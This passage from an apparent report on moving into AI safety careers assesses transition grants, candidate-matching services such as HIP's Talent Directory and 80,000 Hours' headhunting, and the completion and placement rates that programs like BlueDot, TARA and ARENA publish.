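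Working on the transition full-time will almost certainly speed her up, but by less than the extra free time suggests. Jay planned on 25 hours of concentrated work a week and managed about 20 hours in total. At that rate, the engineer would get 520 hours out of 26 weeks. If she could spare eight hours a week while employed, the same work would take 65 weeks, or about 15 months. The grant would then save her nine months, at $7,000 a month. If she could spare 12 hours a week, it would save only about four months, at more than twice the price per month. A grant is worth more to people who have almost no free time, and to those who need to do something, such as an internship, that doesn't fit around a job.

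The premise that she would not pay for it herself is much weaker. After 12 years on a good salary, she may well have $63,000 in savings. Some people in her position would spend it, and a grant to one of them would mostly protect a household's savings. But she might be willing to risk only half of it, and so take three months and accept the first job that came along, or she might give up the idea because her partner objected. The premise is much more likely to hold for a teacher or a mid-level civil servant, who would also need a smaller grant. Funders face a conflict because technical people from well-paid jobs are among those the field most wants and those most able to pay their own way. Funders can't determine from an application form what she would do without the money, and estimating this across many recipients requires comparing them with similar people who received no grant.

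The engineer plans to persuade employers by building a working set of tests and publishing the results. Hiring managers do accept impressive projects as evidence, but Coefficient Giving's four recipients all spent time inside an institution, through a degree, an internship or a research post, before they reached their current jobs. Cai built his tests at the organization that then hired him. People inside an organization can tell a newcomer which problems matter and later vouch for the work. In April, BlueDot Impact told applicants that it did not want to fund "six months alone with a laptop". The engineer would improve her chances if, before resigning, she found a mentor or an organization willing to use her tests. If she can't find either, she will have learned something about demand for her project without giving up her salary.

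She has the least control over the last premise, because the number of openings later on will depend on the field's growth and on how many other engineers are also trying to switch. Hiring can also be slow. One senior professional in *New talent is coming to AI safety* spent eight months in the selection process for a single job. If the engineer begins applying only after finishing her project, the grant will run out long before a process like that ends. She should start applying in the first month or two, even with little to show, and keep enough savings to cover several months after the grant ends.

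The grant speeds her into AI safety only if all four premises hold. If each had a 70 percent chance of holding, and they were independent, the chance of all four would be 24 percent. A funder can reasonably accept those odds because it makes dozens of grants, and a few very good outcomes can justify the rest. The engineer has one career and a family to support, so she needs to know whether she could return to her old work. Returning after six months away is usually easy for a software engineer but may be impossible for a law firm partner or a senior official.

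A grantee also depends on the funder staying in business. When the FTX Future Fund collapsed in 2022, some of its recipients lost money they had planned on. Open Philanthropy recommended $753,162 to support career transition plans for a number of them. Nobody is obliged to provide such support, so grantees should ask for the payment schedule in writing before they resign from their jobs.

Deciding in advance when to stop would help. Jay's rule was to leave the field if he couldn't get a job in it and failed twice to get funding. The engineer could set a stricter rule, such as returning to her old career if she has no offer three months after the grant ends. A date agreed with her partner at the start is easier to keep than one she chooses after nine months of rejections.

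## Matching candidates with employers

A matching service introduces specific candidates to employers who are hiring. On a job board, candidates find openings themselves and apply alongside everyone else. An introduction matters to someone who has finished a course or a grant and is ready to work, but is unknown to hiring managers in the field.

Matching takes three forms. A directory is a database of profiles that employers search themselves. In a referral, someone who knows a candidate gives their name to a particular employer. In an active search, a recruiter works from a job description to find people who could fill the job.

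With a directory, the employer does most of the work. A candidate fills in a profile once, but the hiring manager has to search the profiles, write to people and assess them, and may find nobody suitable. The candidate's main risk is that their current employer will see the profile, so a lawyer who hasn't told her firm she wants to leave may not want a public one.

A referrer has to know the candidate well enough to judge the fit, and stakes some reputation on that judgment. A hiring manager will stop paying attention to a referrer after a few poor suggestions. Referrers therefore have a reason to suggest safe candidates, which works against people with unusual backgrounds.

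In an active search, the recruiter may spend hours without finding anyone the employer hires. Some recruiters also handle later stages. High Impact Recruitment, which serves effective altruism organizations, offers to advertise jobs and screen applicants as well as look for candidates. With all three forms, the employer still chooses whom to hire and bears the consequences of a bad choice.

### The Talent Directory

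High Impact Professionals (HIP), which runs the Impact Accelerator Program, began matching candidates with employers after the FTX Future Fund collapsed in 2022. In *A job matching service for affected FTXFF grantees*, HIP offered to help the fund's grantees find work, and it sent a list of candidates to many organizations. When a reader asked five months later how many had found jobs, HIP didn't know because it had received no feedback.

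In December 2022, High Impact Professionals opened a similar form to anyone who identified with effective altruism and wanted a high-impact job. It especially wanted working professionals, whose experience it thought the community found harder to read. The form became the Talent Directory, which works as follows:

1. The candidate fills in a profile. At the directory's launch in April 2023, High Impact Professionals recorded years of experience, the number of staff and amount of money managed, preferred causes, availability and time spent engaging with effective altruism.
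2. The candidate chooses how HIP may use the profile. HIP can search it for employers, pass it to other recruiters or publish it, and the candidate can withdraw consent at any time.
3. An employer requests access and filters the profiles by experience, location, preferred causes and familiarity with effective altruism.
4. The employer contacts promising people and invites them into its hiring process.
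5. If it hires one of them, HIP asks it to report the hire.

Candidates found by an employer receive an invitation but still have to go through interviews and work tests. Employers who don't want to search can send HIP a job description, and HIP will refer people from its program and wider network.

The fields for staff and budgets suit experienced people, because an employer can find a head of operations who has run a team of 40 even if they have never heard of her. The filter for familiarity with effective altruism could hide her if she has never been to one of the movement's events.

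The directory has grown quickly, according to HIP's announcements, including its summaries of 2024 and 2025 and *HIP is hiring a Director of Programs*.

| Date | Professionals | Organizations | Confirmed hires to date |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | About 600 | Over 20 | Not given |
| Late 2024 | Over 3,000 | 194 | 12 |
| During 2025 | Over 3,500 | Over 200 | Almost 20 |
| September 2025 | Over 4,000 | Not given | 22 |
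| End of 2025 | Over 4,500 | Over 290 | Not given |

Twenty-two hires from 4,000 profiles is about one for every 180. The true number of hires is higher, because High Impact Professionals (HIP) depends on employers and candidates to report them. It often hears much later, and presumably often never hears at all. But even if HIP learns of only one hire in five, the total would be 110, less than 3 percent of the profiles, so a profile alone is unlikely to lead to a job.

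Many of the people listed may have joined recently, found work elsewhere or stopped looking, so an active candidate's chances are probably better than the average. High Impact Professionals (HIP) doesn't say how many of the 22 went into AI safety, and its main example of a satisfied employer, Family Empowerment Media, works on something else. HIP reported in 2024 that Family Empowerment Media had hired two people through the directory and called it its top source of high-quality candidates. A profile is worth creating because it takes little time, but it would be unwise to wait for it to produce an offer.

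### Sharing the finalists

Hiring managers often turn down people they would have been happy to hire, because only one person can have the job. High Impact Professionals (HIP) runs a "Top Candidates" scheme that lets employers refer these people to other employers. HIP gives each employer a private link to send to strong finalists, who decide whether to join. Other employers can then filter HIP's directory for them. The first employer shares no data and can paste the link into its rejection email.

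Employers should learn more from a candidate's status as a finalist elsewhere than from a résumé, which is the candidate's own account. One organization in *New talent is coming to AI safety* found that people with impressive operations résumés did surprisingly badly in work trials. A finalist has usually shown another employer some work and done well against other applicants. Finalist status could particularly help a former civil servant whose old job titles mean little to a research nonprofit. It would be more useful with a short note from the first employer on what the finalist did well.

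By September 2025, more than 200 finalists had joined from about 40 organizations, but HIP had not heard of any hires made specifically through the scheme. It noted that most finalists had joined that year and that news of hires arrives late. At the end of 2025, it reported more nominations and early evidence of hires and fellowships, but gave no number.

HIP thinks uptake is low because many organizations don't know the scheme exists. Incentives may contribute, since sharing a finalist helps another employer, and an organization might prefer to keep the finalist in mind for its own next opening. But pasting in a link takes only a minute, so lack of awareness is the more likely cause. A candidate who comes second can get around this by asking the employer for the link.

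### How 80,000 Hours came back to headhunting

*Annual review December 2017* (2017) listed more headhunting among the ways 80,000 Hours could offer more to each person it coached. The organization ran a headhunting program from 2018 and, according to Todd (2021) in *80,000 Hours Annual Review*, had set out to continue it in 2020. It paused the program in January 2021 because early data suggested that headhunting was less cost-effective than advising, and because the team was running too many programs for its size.

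It restarted the program in 2023 under the name "sourcing". By then it was familiar with more people's careers, and there were more jobs to fill, particularly in AI safety, policy and security. It also thought transformative AI was more likely to arrive soon, which favored programs that produce results quickly. A search can help fill a job within months, whereas advice to a student may take years to have an effect.

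80,000 Hours sends hiring managers lists of promising people, and as of mid-2025 it didn't persuade candidates to apply or help assess them. It conducted 98 searches in 2023 and 129 in 2024, and the average list grew from about 14 names to 31. In April 2025 it launched an automated version. A hiring manager filled in a form, a language model produced a list, and a staff member checked it in as little as five minutes. The team delivered 100 searches in the second quarter of 2025, up from a previous quarterly record of 47.

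By the end of 2025, 80,000 Hours had shifted its effort back to searches led by people and assisted by AI, because it thought a few excellent searches for top organizations were worth more than many faster ones that were only good. Its *Headhunting Associate / Specialist*, a job advertisement from summer 2026, describes the current method. A headhunter talks to the hiring manager for 15 to 30 minutes or reads their comments on an initial list. The headhunter then uses a language model to write a scoring rubric and apply it to a database of more than 16,000 people, reviews the top 100 to 300, and sends the best candidates to the employer. This takes two to five hours.

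In the latest quarter the advertisement covers, the team ran 187 searches for 79 organizations. Hiring managers contacted more than 2,000 of the suggested candidates, or about 11 per search, so getting one of these emails is encouraging but doesn't guarantee a job.

80,000 Hours has published several measures of the results, and they are easy to confuse:

- From 2023 to its mid-2025 review, it conducted 491 searches and learned of 24 placements in which the search made some difference, about one for every 20 searches. Many searches were recent, so more hires may have followed.
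- Fifteen cases in 2025 met a stricter test. The employer had not been considering the person, who had not applied by another route.
- Since the start of 2025, the service has "helped place" more than 40 people, a looser description that doesn't say what would have happened otherwise.
- There is about a one in six chance that the person who eventually gets a job is on the list 80,000 Hours sends, according to 80,000 Hours' *Talent Database Lead*, another advertisement from 2026.

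The one in six figure includes people who would have applied anyway. If all 187 searches in that quarter ended in a hire, about 31 of the people hired would have been on a list. That is nearly as many placements as the service has claimed in total since the start of 2025, so many of the listed people who were hired would probably have got the job without the list.

According to the same advertisement, roughly half of the people hired for these jobs were never in the database, and for the most important searches the share was closer to two-thirds. The other half were in it, so the headhunters picked out only about a third of the hires they could have found. 80,000 Hours says it often knows too little about a person's strengths and interests, and that a résumé doesn't show the scope and quality of someone's work. Experienced outsiders are especially likely to be missing from the database or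 misjudged, so they should give the organization a full account of what they have done and which jobs they would take.

For comparison, 80,000 Hours knows of 142 people who found an opportunity through its job board in 2024. The board also covers volunteer projects and causes other than AI, and some of the 142 would have seen the opening elsewhere. Still, a candidate who waits for headhunters and ignores advertisements is making a mistake.

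### Introductions from courses and advisers

Successif's advisers introduce advisees to employers, and BlueDot Impact introduces promising participants in its technical course to hiring managers. Both organizations can judge qualities that a database search would miss, such as how a person argues or handles rejection.

However, passing on candidates' names can be laborious. *Someone needs to fix talent in AI Safety, Please* (2026), by the director of a program called Frame, describes how Frame's staff get names from organizations such as BlueDot. They find a contact, ask for the list of applicants who have agreed to share their details, search a spreadsheet by hand and export the suitable names. Those people must then fill in Frame's own application, which repeats some questions they have already answered.

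Kairos, which runs SPAR, is trying to make this easier. Its 2026 job advertisement, *Generalist (Talent Ops)*, describes Talent Commons, a shared database for partners such as MATS and GovAI that lists only people who consent. Kairos also wants to suggest candidates to hiring managers before they ask. It has raised $50 million for this and its other programs, so it has money to expand.

A shared database would save time, but its users would still have to decide what to look for. In an interview for *New talent is coming to AI safety*, one person who works in matching said an employer had asked for candidates with taste, judgment and a unique online presence, without defining any of them. A referrer who has worked with a candidate can at least describe what she did, while a stranger sorting a spreadsheet will probably rely on familiar names and programs.

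### Who gets the job, and when

An introduction changes who gets a job if the employer would otherwise have missed the candidate, but not if the candidate would have applied and been hired anyway. The 15 strict cases at 80,000 Hours are good evidence that introductions do sometimes change who gets the job. 80,000 Hours also says these jobs would probably have stayed empty, but its test doesn't establish that, because the employer might have hired the runner-up instead.

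The value of introducing a candidate to an employer depends on how much better that candidate is than the person the employer would otherwise have hired. 80,000 Hours argues that the best applicant is often much better than the second-best, and says that many employers it helps agree. This is plausible for jobs that few people can do well, such as research lead or chief executive. The difference may be small for a post that attracts hundreds of applicants and has several strong finalists.

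Filling a post sooner can matter as much as finding a better candidate. HIP counts up to two and a half years of work when it values a hire, and treats an earlier start as a small extra. But filling a post three months sooner adds a tenth of that period, and hiring someone in place of a runner-up who would have been 90 percent as good also adds about a tenth. If the finalists are similarly good and the post would otherwise stay open for months, most of the benefit of an introduction comes from speed.

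80,000 Hours could measure both effects, because it now receives more requests than it can handle. It could choose at random which of several similar requests to take on, then compare the two groups on how long the jobs stayed open and whether the employers were still satisfied with their hires a year later.

Introductions can help before there is a vacancy. 80,000 Hours (2018) describes an advisee, Cullen, whose adviser suggested AI policy in 2017 and introduced him to several people in the field. This led to an internship and then a job offer, and both Cullen and 80,000 Hours thought he would probably not have taken that path otherwise. A search to fill an open post would not have helped him at the start, because he wasn't yet looking for that kind of work. Many experienced professionals are in the same position, and talking to someone who does the job may help them more than being on a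 list of candidates.

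## Who completes the courses and programs

A completion rate is the share of people starting a program who meet its requirements for finishing. Organizers decide who counts as having started and what counts as finishing, so two accurate reports can give very different rates for the same course.

### One course, several rates

AIS Collab Germany runs an introductory course through weekly discussion groups. In winter 2023 it received 118 applications and confirmed places for nearly all of the applicants. Only 63 people attended at least one session. Thirty completed the course, which is 25 percent of applicants and 48 percent of attendees.

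The two rates differ because 55 people signed up but never attended. Signing up for a free course takes little effort, and many people do it before deciding whether they have the time. A professional who is sure she will attend the first session can use the higher rate, which excludes the no-shows, but an organizer working out how many facilitators to recruit needs the lower one.

Changing the requirement for completion can affect the rate even more. At AIS Collab Germany, fewer than five people submitted the optional project. If only they had counted as finishers, the completion rate among attendees would have been below 7 percent, though more people would presumably have done a project if it had been required.

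BlueDot Impact has published several measures of how far people got in its March 2024 AI Alignment course, which had weekly discussions followed by a project. The figures below are based on Jones (2024), *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, and BlueDot Impact's *AI Alignment June 2024 retro*.

| Possible requirement | Share of participants who met it |
|---|---|
| Did not drop out | 83% |
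| Attended the eighth session | 71% |
| Submitted a project | 36% |
| Missed at most one session | About 30% |
| Submitted a project that BlueDot judged high quality | 15% |

BlueDot's rule for awarding certificates combined two of the possible measures of completion, attendance and project submission. *Systems and processes retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* (Jones, 2024) reports that participants earned a certificate by attending almost all the weekly discussions, or by attending most of them and submitting a project of at least moderate quality. An employer could not tell from the certificate which requirement a candidate had met.

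### TARA's fourteen Saturdays

The Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (TARA) is a free program in the Asia-Pacific region for people with strong programming or machine learning skills who can't move abroad or stop working. Its first round ran in Sydney and Melbourne on 14 Saturdays from March 1 to May 31, 2025. The organizers described it in *Widening AI Safety's talent pipeline by meeting people where they are* in September 2025.

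Each group met in person from 9:30 a.m. to 5 p.m. The day began with an hour's lecture, and participants then wrote code in pairs, with a new partner every week and a teaching assistant helping remotely. They used material from ARENA, the full-time bootcamp, and covered about one ARENA day each week:

- three weeks on the foundations of machine learning
- five on interpretability and on transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models
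- three on evaluations
- three on a project of their own.

Before the project phase, participants studied for an average of three hours and 25 minutes a week outside the Saturday sessions. Including those sessions, the total was almost 11 hours a week, about twice the load of most part-time courses in the field.

The organizers received 46 applications and chose 21 people based on the written forms, without interviews. The group included full-time software engineers, students up to master's level and academic machine learning researchers. In its announcement for 2026, TARA put the share of full-time professionals at 45 percent.

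Each participant paid a bond of A$150. TARA returned A$165 to those who attended at least 10 of the 14 sessions and completed a project. Nineteen people met both conditions, or 90 percent of those who started and 41 percent of those who applied.

Nineteen of the 21 participants finished, which is a high rate for such a demanding program. If 45 percent of the participants were professionals, there were about nine of them, and at least seven must have finished because only two people left. But the group was small. If two more people had left, the rate would have been 81 percent, and 19 out of 21 is statistically compatible with a long-run rate anywhere from about 70 to 99 percent.

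The attendance rule probably helped people finish, because a parent could miss one Saturday a month for a child's birthday or a family visit. Meeting in person may also have helped, because a programming partner would notice an absence.

The bond's effect is harder to determine. A$150 is small compared with giving up 14 Saturdays, and a software engineer is unlikely to stay in a course they dislike to get it back. The bond may have helped earlier, by making people check their calendars before accepting a place. TARA had no comparison group without a bond, so its results can't separate the bond's effect from the other explanations. BlueDot considered charging for its courses but decided against it, partly because several promising people, often civil servants and students, said the cost would stop them. A refundable bond is a smaller obstacle of the same kind.

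TARA has since grown, accepting about 75 people in six cities for its first round of 2026, its founder wrote in *Yanni Kyriacos's Quick takes*. A group of that size would test the 90 percent figure much better, but the results listed in *Zac Broeren's Quick takes* to advertise the second round cover satisfaction and careers, not completion.

### How other programs compare

Carreras con Impacto runs two online courses on global catastrophic risks, including AI, for students in Latin America. One takes eight hours, and the other takes 16 hours over eight weeks. Carreras con Impacto accepted 351 of 1,449 applicants and reports a completion rate of 67 percent. If that rate is for accepted applicants, about 236 people finished.

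ARENA, the full-time bootcamp whose material TARA uses, received 571 applications for its eighth round and made 30 offers. Of the 27 people who started, 26 finished.

| Program | Applied | Started | Completed | Share of applicants | Share of starters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TARA, 2025 | 46 | 21 | 19 | 41% | 90% |
| AIS Collab Germany, winter 2023 | 118 | 63 | 30 | 25% | 48% |
| AIS Collab Germany, summer 2024 | 83 | 60 | 38 | 46% | 63% |
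| Carreras con Impacto | 1,449 | 351 accepted | About 236 | 16% | 67% of those accepted |
| ARENA, eighth round (full-time) | 571 | 27 | 26 | 5% | 96% |

Among these programs, the more demanding ones did not have lower completion rates. AIS Collab Germany asked for two or three hours of preparation a week and lost about half its participants in winter 2023, with weekly attendance falling from around 90 percent to 40 percent by week eight. TARA required far more time and lost two people. The most likely reason is that the programs differed in how they selected participants. AIS Collab Germany accepted almost everyone, including people who were only curious, while TARA rejected more than half its applicants and ARENA about 95 percent. High Impact Professionals also vets its applicants and loses very few participants.

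AIS Collab Germany drew a similar lesson from its own results and recommended compulsory exercises and projects, stricter requirements for certificates, and clearer warnings about the time involved. These changes would probably raise the completion rate among starters, but partly by discouraging people who would otherwise have come to three sessions and learned something.

None of the German or Latin American figures is a good guide to how many experienced professionals will finish a course. Carreras con Impacto recruits students, who have less to lose by dropping out and often have exams during the course. AIS Collab Germany admits professionals but mainly targets people early in their careers, and it doesn't report the two groups separately.

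### How BlueDot began tracking attendance

In 2022, BlueDot Impact did not know who was attending its courses. Facilitators could report attendance on a form after each session, but they mostly ignored it. At the start of 2023, according to BlueDot Impact's *Who we are*, the course was still on a static web page, and staff could not tell whether participants had done the reading. By the end of that year, BlueDot had built its own video-meeting system, which recorded who joined each session.

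Staff could then act while a course was still running. In March 2024 they began using software to remove anyone who missed two sessions in a row. Because of a bug, it also removed some people who should have stayed and sent confusing emails to others. Jones saw no clear benefit in the attendance data, though the bug made this a poor test of automatic removal.

BlueDot also began disbanding groups that had become too small and moving their members to other groups, so that each discussion had enough people. But some participants in the June 2024 course were frustrated at losing their group or their regular time. Someone with a demanding job may have only one free evening a week, and might have to drop out if no other group meets then.

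Participants could also switch groups themselves when their usual group didn't work for them that week. They made 1,052 requests to switch during the March 2024 course, and staff had to handle 15 percent of them manually. Switching helps people who travel for work, but too much of it keeps group members from getting to know each other.

The share of BlueDot Impact participants who submitted a project rose from 17 percent in February 2023 to 36 percent in March 2024 and 50 percent in June 2024. For the June course, BlueDot kept people in the same group for their projects and gave them templates and regular goals. It made these changes all at once, so it is unclear which helped most. Attendance at the eighth weekly discussion fell slightly, from 71 percent in March to 67 percent in June. BlueDot suspected this was because it had added an extra week to the course.

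If one extra week can lower completion by a few percentage points, a shorter course should raise it. The June 2024 course ran until October, whereas BlueDot's main courses now take five or six weeks part-time. That leaves far fewer weeks in which a deadline or a sick child can interfere, so the 2024 rates may understate how many professionals finish today.

### Who finishes

Professionals had the best attendance in the March 2024 course. According to Jones, they attended 7.6 sessions on average, compared with 5.9 for undergraduates and 4.5 for the few high school students BlueDot had admitted. They also missed fewer of the sessions they were due to attend, 1.8 on average compared with 3.2 for undergraduates.

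Part of this gap opened before the course began. Among people who came at least once, the averages were 8.5 sessions for professionals and 7.6 for undergraduates. Comparing the two sets of averages implies that about 11 percent of professionals and 22 percent of undergraduates never came at all, which accounts for roughly half the difference between them. (These figures probably include people who never confirmed a place, because 93 percent of confirmed participants reached their first session.)

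Jones suggested that professionals have more regular schedules, are more used to being where they need to be, and may be more serious if they take an online course at all. The last explanation limits what other professionals can conclude from the result, because people who doubted they could fit the course in, such as a surgeon or a junior partner with no free evenings, probably never applied.

The pattern was different for projects, where PhD students were the most likely to submit high-quality work (27 percent) and postdocs and professors the least likely (6 percent). Jones thought PhD students benefited from having flexible time and already doing similar work. Postdocs and professors also do research for a living, so free time may explain most of the difference between the two groups.

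Seniority seems to both help and hinder completion. The applicants BlueDot rated most highly, many of whom held senior positions, were often keener to enter the field but also busier. They were about as likely as other participants to attend nearly every session (28 percent versus 30 percent) and to submit a high-quality project (14 percent versus 12 percent). Some told BlueDot they didn't need a project because their job already involved such work. One participant, who worked in national security, did a project but could not share it. A completion rate based on submitted projects would exclude such people, even if they had learned what they came for.

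Dropout also varied with how participants heard about the course. The average rate was 17 percent, but it was 7 percent among people who found the course through a search engine and 33 percent among the few BlueDot had accepted through LinkedIn advertisements. People who went looking for a course were probably more committed than those who clicked on an advertisement.

The evidence on region is less direct because BlueDot did not publish completion by country. It did identify a group of strong participants, who may not all have finished the course, from their applications, projects and facilitators' recommendations. Among those whose country it knew, 94 percent came from countries with an average income per person above $20,000, compared with 81 percent of other participants. Jones considered differences in education, money, free time and internet quality as possible causes. Even a motivated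 participant may struggle to follow a video discussion on a poor connection.

None of these programs publishes completion rates by profession, hours of paid work or family duties. A programmer who works four days a week and a lawyer who works 60 hours and has two small children are both professionals, but their chances of finishing surely differ. The BlueDot data show that having a job is no handicap in general, but they don't show whether a job like the lawyer's is. Organizers could find out by adding two questions to the application form and comparing the answers with their existing attendance records.

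Most people who enroll in large self-paced online courses typically don't finish them. Comparing their completion rates with those of cohort courses is unfair because anyone can enroll in a self-paced course with a click and stop after one video. A fairer comparison would follow similar people studying the same material with and without a group.

TARA asked its 19 finishers how likely they would have been to complete the ARENA curriculum alone. The average answer was 42 percent, and nine of them answered 30 percent or lower. People who have just enjoyed a program may exaggerate how much they needed it. The full curriculum was also longer than what they had completed, since TARA left out part of it and would have needed 25 weeks to cover it all.

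## How many participants reach AI safety jobs

A program's transition rate is the share of a stated group of participants who hold a new role of the intended kind by a stated date. Published rates range from under 15 percent to 90 percent, and much of that spread comes from differences in what the programs count.

### What a rate has to state

To interpret a transition rate, a reader needs to know who is in the group, which roles count, by what date, and who checked. Suppose that 100 people start a course and 70 finish it. A year later, the organizers hear from 40 of the finishers. Ten have paid jobs in AI safety, though two of them already had those jobs before the course. Another four are on short fellowships, and six have jobs in other fields that the organizers consider impactful. The organizers could report any of these figures:

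- 50 percent of those who replied are in impactful roles (20 of 40).
- 29 percent of graduates are in impactful roles (20 of 70).
- 8 percent of those who started have moved into a paid AI safety job (8 of 100).

All three figures are correct. The last matters most to an applicant who wants an AI safety job, although it is too low if some of the people who never replied also found jobs.

Placement rates depend on when participants are surveyed, because hiring is slow. American universities commonly survey graduates six months after they receive their degrees. The University of Washington (2026), for example, does this to meet the reporting requirements of a national association of colleges and employers. A senior professional may have to wait longer than a new graduate for a suitable opening, so a survey after 12 or 18 months would be fairer.

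Surveys also tend to overstate success, because people with good news are more likely to reply. Providence College's *Graduate First Destination Outcomes* addresses this by giving a "knowledge rate", the share of graduates whose outcome the college knows, so readers can see how much is unknown. For people who completed its graduate programs between summer 2024 and summer 2025, the rate was 65 percent, or 192 of 294. Only 66 of the 192 answered the survey, and the college found the other 126 through LinkedIn and similar sources. It reports that 98 percent were working or studying. If that means 98 percent of the 192, at least 64 percent of all the graduates were.

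### Which jobs count

A safety role is a paid job whose main purpose is AI safety. Most outcomes are easy to classify under this definition, but several common ones are harder.

A three-month AI safety research fellowship usually pays a stipend, so it arguably counts as an AI safety job while it lasts. But someone who left a permanent job for it will soon be looking for work again. Programs could report fellowships separately, or check on participants after most fellowships have ended. Some of the alumni successes ARENA advertises are places at MATS, LASR Labs and Pivotal, which are training or research programs. High Impact Professionals (HIP) lists MATS among the organizations its participants have joined, without saying whether they joined as staff or as fellows.

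Unpaid work doesn't count as an AI safety job, however useful it is. High Impact Professionals sensibly puts skilled volunteers in a separate group of people who are "taking concrete actions" toward a high-impact career. In August 2026 that group had 215 members, more than twice the number who had changed careers.

Working at an AI company is weak evidence that a participant has a safety role, because most staff at these companies don't work on safety. A security engineer who protects model weights has a safety role, but a product manager who improves the billing system at the same company doesn't, even if the company has a large safety team.

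Successif sometimes recommends a stepping-stone job, such as auditing AI systems for problems unrelated to catastrophic risk. This doesn't yet count as an AI safety job, though it may be what the adviser and advisee planned. A program could report such jobs as an intermediate outcome and check two years later who had moved into AI safety jobs. Without that second check, nobody can tell whether the career change is going as planned or has stalled.

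PhDs are another borderline case. ARENA has counted PhD places among full-time positions in AI safety, which is reasonable for a 24-year-old who wants to do research, but for a 45-year-old engineer a PhD would be several more years of preparation.

### High Impact Professionals' falling percentage

In spring 2025, High Impact Professionals (HIP) reported that 38 of the 143 people (27 percent) in the first four rounds of its Impact Accelerator Program had moved into high-impact careers. The count was 79 of 359 (22 percent) by May 2026 and 97 of 569 (17 percent) in August. Before these counts, the figure was 16 of 49 (33 percent), which Neel Nanda quoted in his comment on HIP's funding appeal.

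The number of career changes rose each time, but the number of participants rose faster, and recent participants have had less time to change careers. Between May and August, HIP added the 210 people in its eighth and ninth rounds. The ninth began in mid-July, so its participants had just finished the six-week program or were still in it when HIP published the August count. Few people can plan and complete a career change that quickly.

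The 18 career changes that HIP added over the summer could have come from any round. If all 18 came from the first seven rounds, 97 of the 359 people in those rounds had changed careers, or 27 percent. If none did, the rate was 22 percent. The rate for people who had about six months or more to change careers was therefore probably between 22 and 27 percent, and the drop to 17 percent is no reason to think the program got worse.

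Timing explains the earlier fall from 27 to 22 percent less well. Most of the first 143 participants took part in 2024, and HIP counted them in spring 2025. The next three rounds had 216 participants, whom HIP counted in May 2026, so they had roughly as long to move. Between the two counts, the total number who had moved rose by 41. Even if all 41 came from the newer rounds, they would be only 19 percent of the 216. The later participants may have been less ready to move or faced more competition for jobs.

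High Impact Professionals (HIP) may also have become stricter about what it counts. In its summary of 2025, it said that it had removed a small number of career changes that did not happen. It must therefore have counted some people before their moves were certain, perhaps when they accepted an offer or decided to found a charity. If it removed five, as many as 46 of the 216 newer participants could have moved, or 21 percent, which is still well below 27 percent. The correction is a reason to treat the latest figures as provisional.

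High Impact Professionals' *Applications Open for Impact Accelerator Program*, dated February 21, 2026, gives an earlier count of 76 career changes among 359 people. The May count, about three months later, covers the same number of people, and HIP presumably learned of three more career changes in between. The February post describes the 359 as people who completed the program, while the May post describes them as participants, but so few people dropped out that the difference hardly affects the rate.

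High Impact Professionals (HIP) reported 36 career changes and 122 program participants for 2024. The resulting ratio of 30 percent may not be the program's success rate, because the 36 seem to include career changes through any of HIP's services. Some of those people may have taken part in 2023 or only used its directory. The 38 of 143 is a better figure because it covers a defined group. The same problem affects 2025, when HIP estimated that it had supported more than 50 career changes across all its activities, "mainly" through the program.

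HIP calculates its career-change rate out of all participants, so those it has lost touch with presumably count as not having changed careers. This makes the rate more conservative than one based on survey replies. HIP plans to improve its follow-up with alumni in 2026, which could reveal more career changes.

HIP counts moves into any cause, so none of these figures is a transition rate for AI safety. If, hypothetically, a third of the 97 had moved into AI safety, they would make up about 6 percent of all participants. The rate among participants who wanted AI safety jobs would be higher, but HIP doesn't publish how many participants wanted one.

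### BlueDot's 25 percent

BlueDot Impact advertises on its homepage that 25 percent of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months of completing a course." It doesn't define an impactful role, say how many graduates it followed, or explain how it learned what they were doing. It does not appear to have published these details elsewhere, so outsiders can't check the claim.

"Impactful roles" almost certainly covers more than AI safety jobs. A quarter of BlueDot's 10,000 alumni would be 2,500 people, and 80,000 Hours estimates that only a few thousand work in the whole field. Some alumni took the biosecurity course and others finished less than six months ago, but even allowing for them, one course provider's graduates seem unlikely to have taken that many new AI safety jobs.

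BlueDot Impact has said that hundreds of its graduates work at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute. Olson's count implies about 170 safety staff at the two companies together, and the 2025 count of the field put the institute at roughly 75 people. These counts are rough and the field is growing, but unless they are far too low, either most of the safety staff across the three organizations took a BlueDot course or many of the graduates there do work other than safety.

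The 25 percent figure has also stayed the same as BlueDot has grown. According to a summary on Longterm Wiki, an older version of the homepage gave the same figure when BlueDot claimed more than 6,000 alumni. The rate may have held steady, or BlueDot may have calculated it once and not updated it since.

In a 2025 job advertisement, BlueDot Impact said it had trained about 5,000 people and around 1,000 graduates worked in "high-impact jobs". That is 20 percent of everyone trained, or 25 percent if 4,000 of them graduated, so the two claims could be consistent. But the advertisement sets no six-month limit, and the 1,000 could include people who already had such jobs when they enrolled.

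BlueDot's homepage figure looks better than HIP's because it leaves out dropouts. If 70 percent of the people who start a course finish it, 25 percent of graduates is 17.5 percent of starters. BlueDot also doesn't separate professionals from students. It says many of its alumni have moved from industry into safety roles, but gives no number.

BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI Alignment Course Impact* gives a clearer figure, reporting that 37 percent of that year's participants were working roughly full-time on AI safety when BlueDot followed up in 2024. BlueDot could report later courses in the same way.

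### ARENA's counts on the last day

ARENA is a selective full-time bootcamp that lasts four or five weeks. It surveys participants on the last day and reports how many have a confirmed full-time position in AI safety starting within four months.

In the bootcamp's fourth round, which ended in October 2024, four of 33 participants had an AI safety role. In the fifth, in spring 2025, eight of 28 had one, mainly as research scientists or doctoral students, but most of them had their offers before the bootcamp started. When the sixth round ended in October 2025, four of 27 had a role, and one other person had found a part-time one.

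ARENA reported no confirmed full-time offers among the 29 participants in its seventh round, which ended in February 2026, though four were in hiring processes. It described the job market in technical AI safety as "highly competitive". When the eighth round ended in June, six of its 26 participants had confirmed positions, but all six had them before they arrived.

Over the five rounds, 22 of 143 participants (15 percent) left with a confirmed position. At least 11 of the 22 already had the position when the bootcamp began, so at most 11 participants (8 percent) found one during it.

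This is a poor measure of what eventually happens to participants, because five weeks is too short for most hiring processes. At the end of the eighth round, another six participants were in hiring processes, eight were applying, and five planned to apply. A survey a year later would show how many had been hired. ARENA names Apollo Research, METR and the UK AI Security Institute among its alumni's employers, but this list doesn't show how many alumni found such jobs.

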